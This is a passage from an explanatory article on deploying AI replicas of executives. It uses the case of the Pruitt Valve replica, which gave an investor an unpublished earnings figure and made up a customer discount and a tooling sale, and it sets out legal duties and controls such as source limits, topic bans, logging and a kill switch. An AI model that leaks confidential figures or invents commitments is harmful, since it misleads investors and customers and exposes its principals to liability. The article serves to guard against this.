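| What to tell the market | The real figure | That the figure was wrong and the forecast stands |

If the figure is real and the leak was unintentional, Regulation FD requires the company to publish it promptly. It must do so within 24 hours after a senior official learns of the leak, or by the start of the next day's trading if that is later. If the head of investor relations reads the chat at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and realizes what it means, the company must publish the figure by 10 a.m. on Thursday at the latest.

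Leaving the chats unread would be a dangerous way to delay the deadline, which runs from when an official finds out. Regulation FD treats a disclosure as intentional if the person making it was reckless about whether the information was material and unpublished, and intentional disclosures have to reach everyone at the same time. Putting draft accounts in the archive and then not checking what the replica says about them could well look reckless.

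If the model invented the figure, the fund would struggle to prove fraud, because nobody at Pruitt Valve knew about the answer. US law also gives companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong. The company's defence becomes much weaker if an official reads the answer on Wednesday and leaves the replica running, or if the logs show that the replica had invented figures before.

The company has to find the source of the figure before it corrects anything. It would naturally want to announce that a faulty chatbot had made up the number, but if the draft accounts do show $1.30, that announcement would mislead the whole market, and this time somebody at the company could have known it was false.

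### Running the replica

Pruitt Valve could have prevented the real leak by giving the replica only published documents. Keeping draft accounts out of the replica's archive is a stronger safeguard than telling the model not to discuss them. Somebody should approve each document before it goes in and remove it when a newer one replaces it. Meta's plan to train a replica on Zuckerberg's recent strategic thinking is riskier, because that thinking may include plans Meta hasn't announced.

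A replica limited to approved sources can still invent figures, so the company also has to bar it from some subjects. With investors, these should include current and future earnings, mergers and anything else that could move the share price. The ban has to cover hints as well as numbers, because a fund manager can learn almost as much from "I'm comfortable with what analysts expect" as from a figure. The replica should refuse such questions in the same words every time, because an investor could learn something from a cheerful refusal one month and a curt one the next. A separate program can block prohibited answers that the model gives despite its instructions.

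To trace the $1.30, the company needs to log the conversation, the passages the software retrieved, the system prompt version and the exact time. It should also record which notice the investor saw, in case she later claims that nobody told her she was talking to an AI. A program can flag possible earnings figures immediately, and someone in investor relations should review the flagged chats every trading day. Access to staff chats should be more restricted, since employees won't ask honest questions if their managers can read them.

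When somebody finds a mistake, they should first stop the replica from repeating it, then search the logs for everyone who received the same answer. Pruitt Valve should tell the plant manager directly whether it will honor the discount, and tell the engineer that Pruitt never asked him to sell the tooling. A mistake about earnings may need a public announcement. One named person should be able to switch the replica off without Pruitt's approval, because Pruitt may be unreachable when it starts giving out made-up figures.

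Finally, people need a way to reach a human who can give a binding answer. The plant manager needs a salesperson who can set prices, the engineer needs his manager, and the fund manager needs the investor-relations office, which can give only public information. Few of them need Pruitt herself, but she should still take analysts' questions and announce layoffs in person. SHRM likewise advises companies to leave moments of change and uncertainty to people. Siemiatkowski expects talking to a real person to become "a VIP thing" that customers may pay extra for. A company that uses a replica shouldn't charge for this, because customers may need a human to correct what the replica told them.
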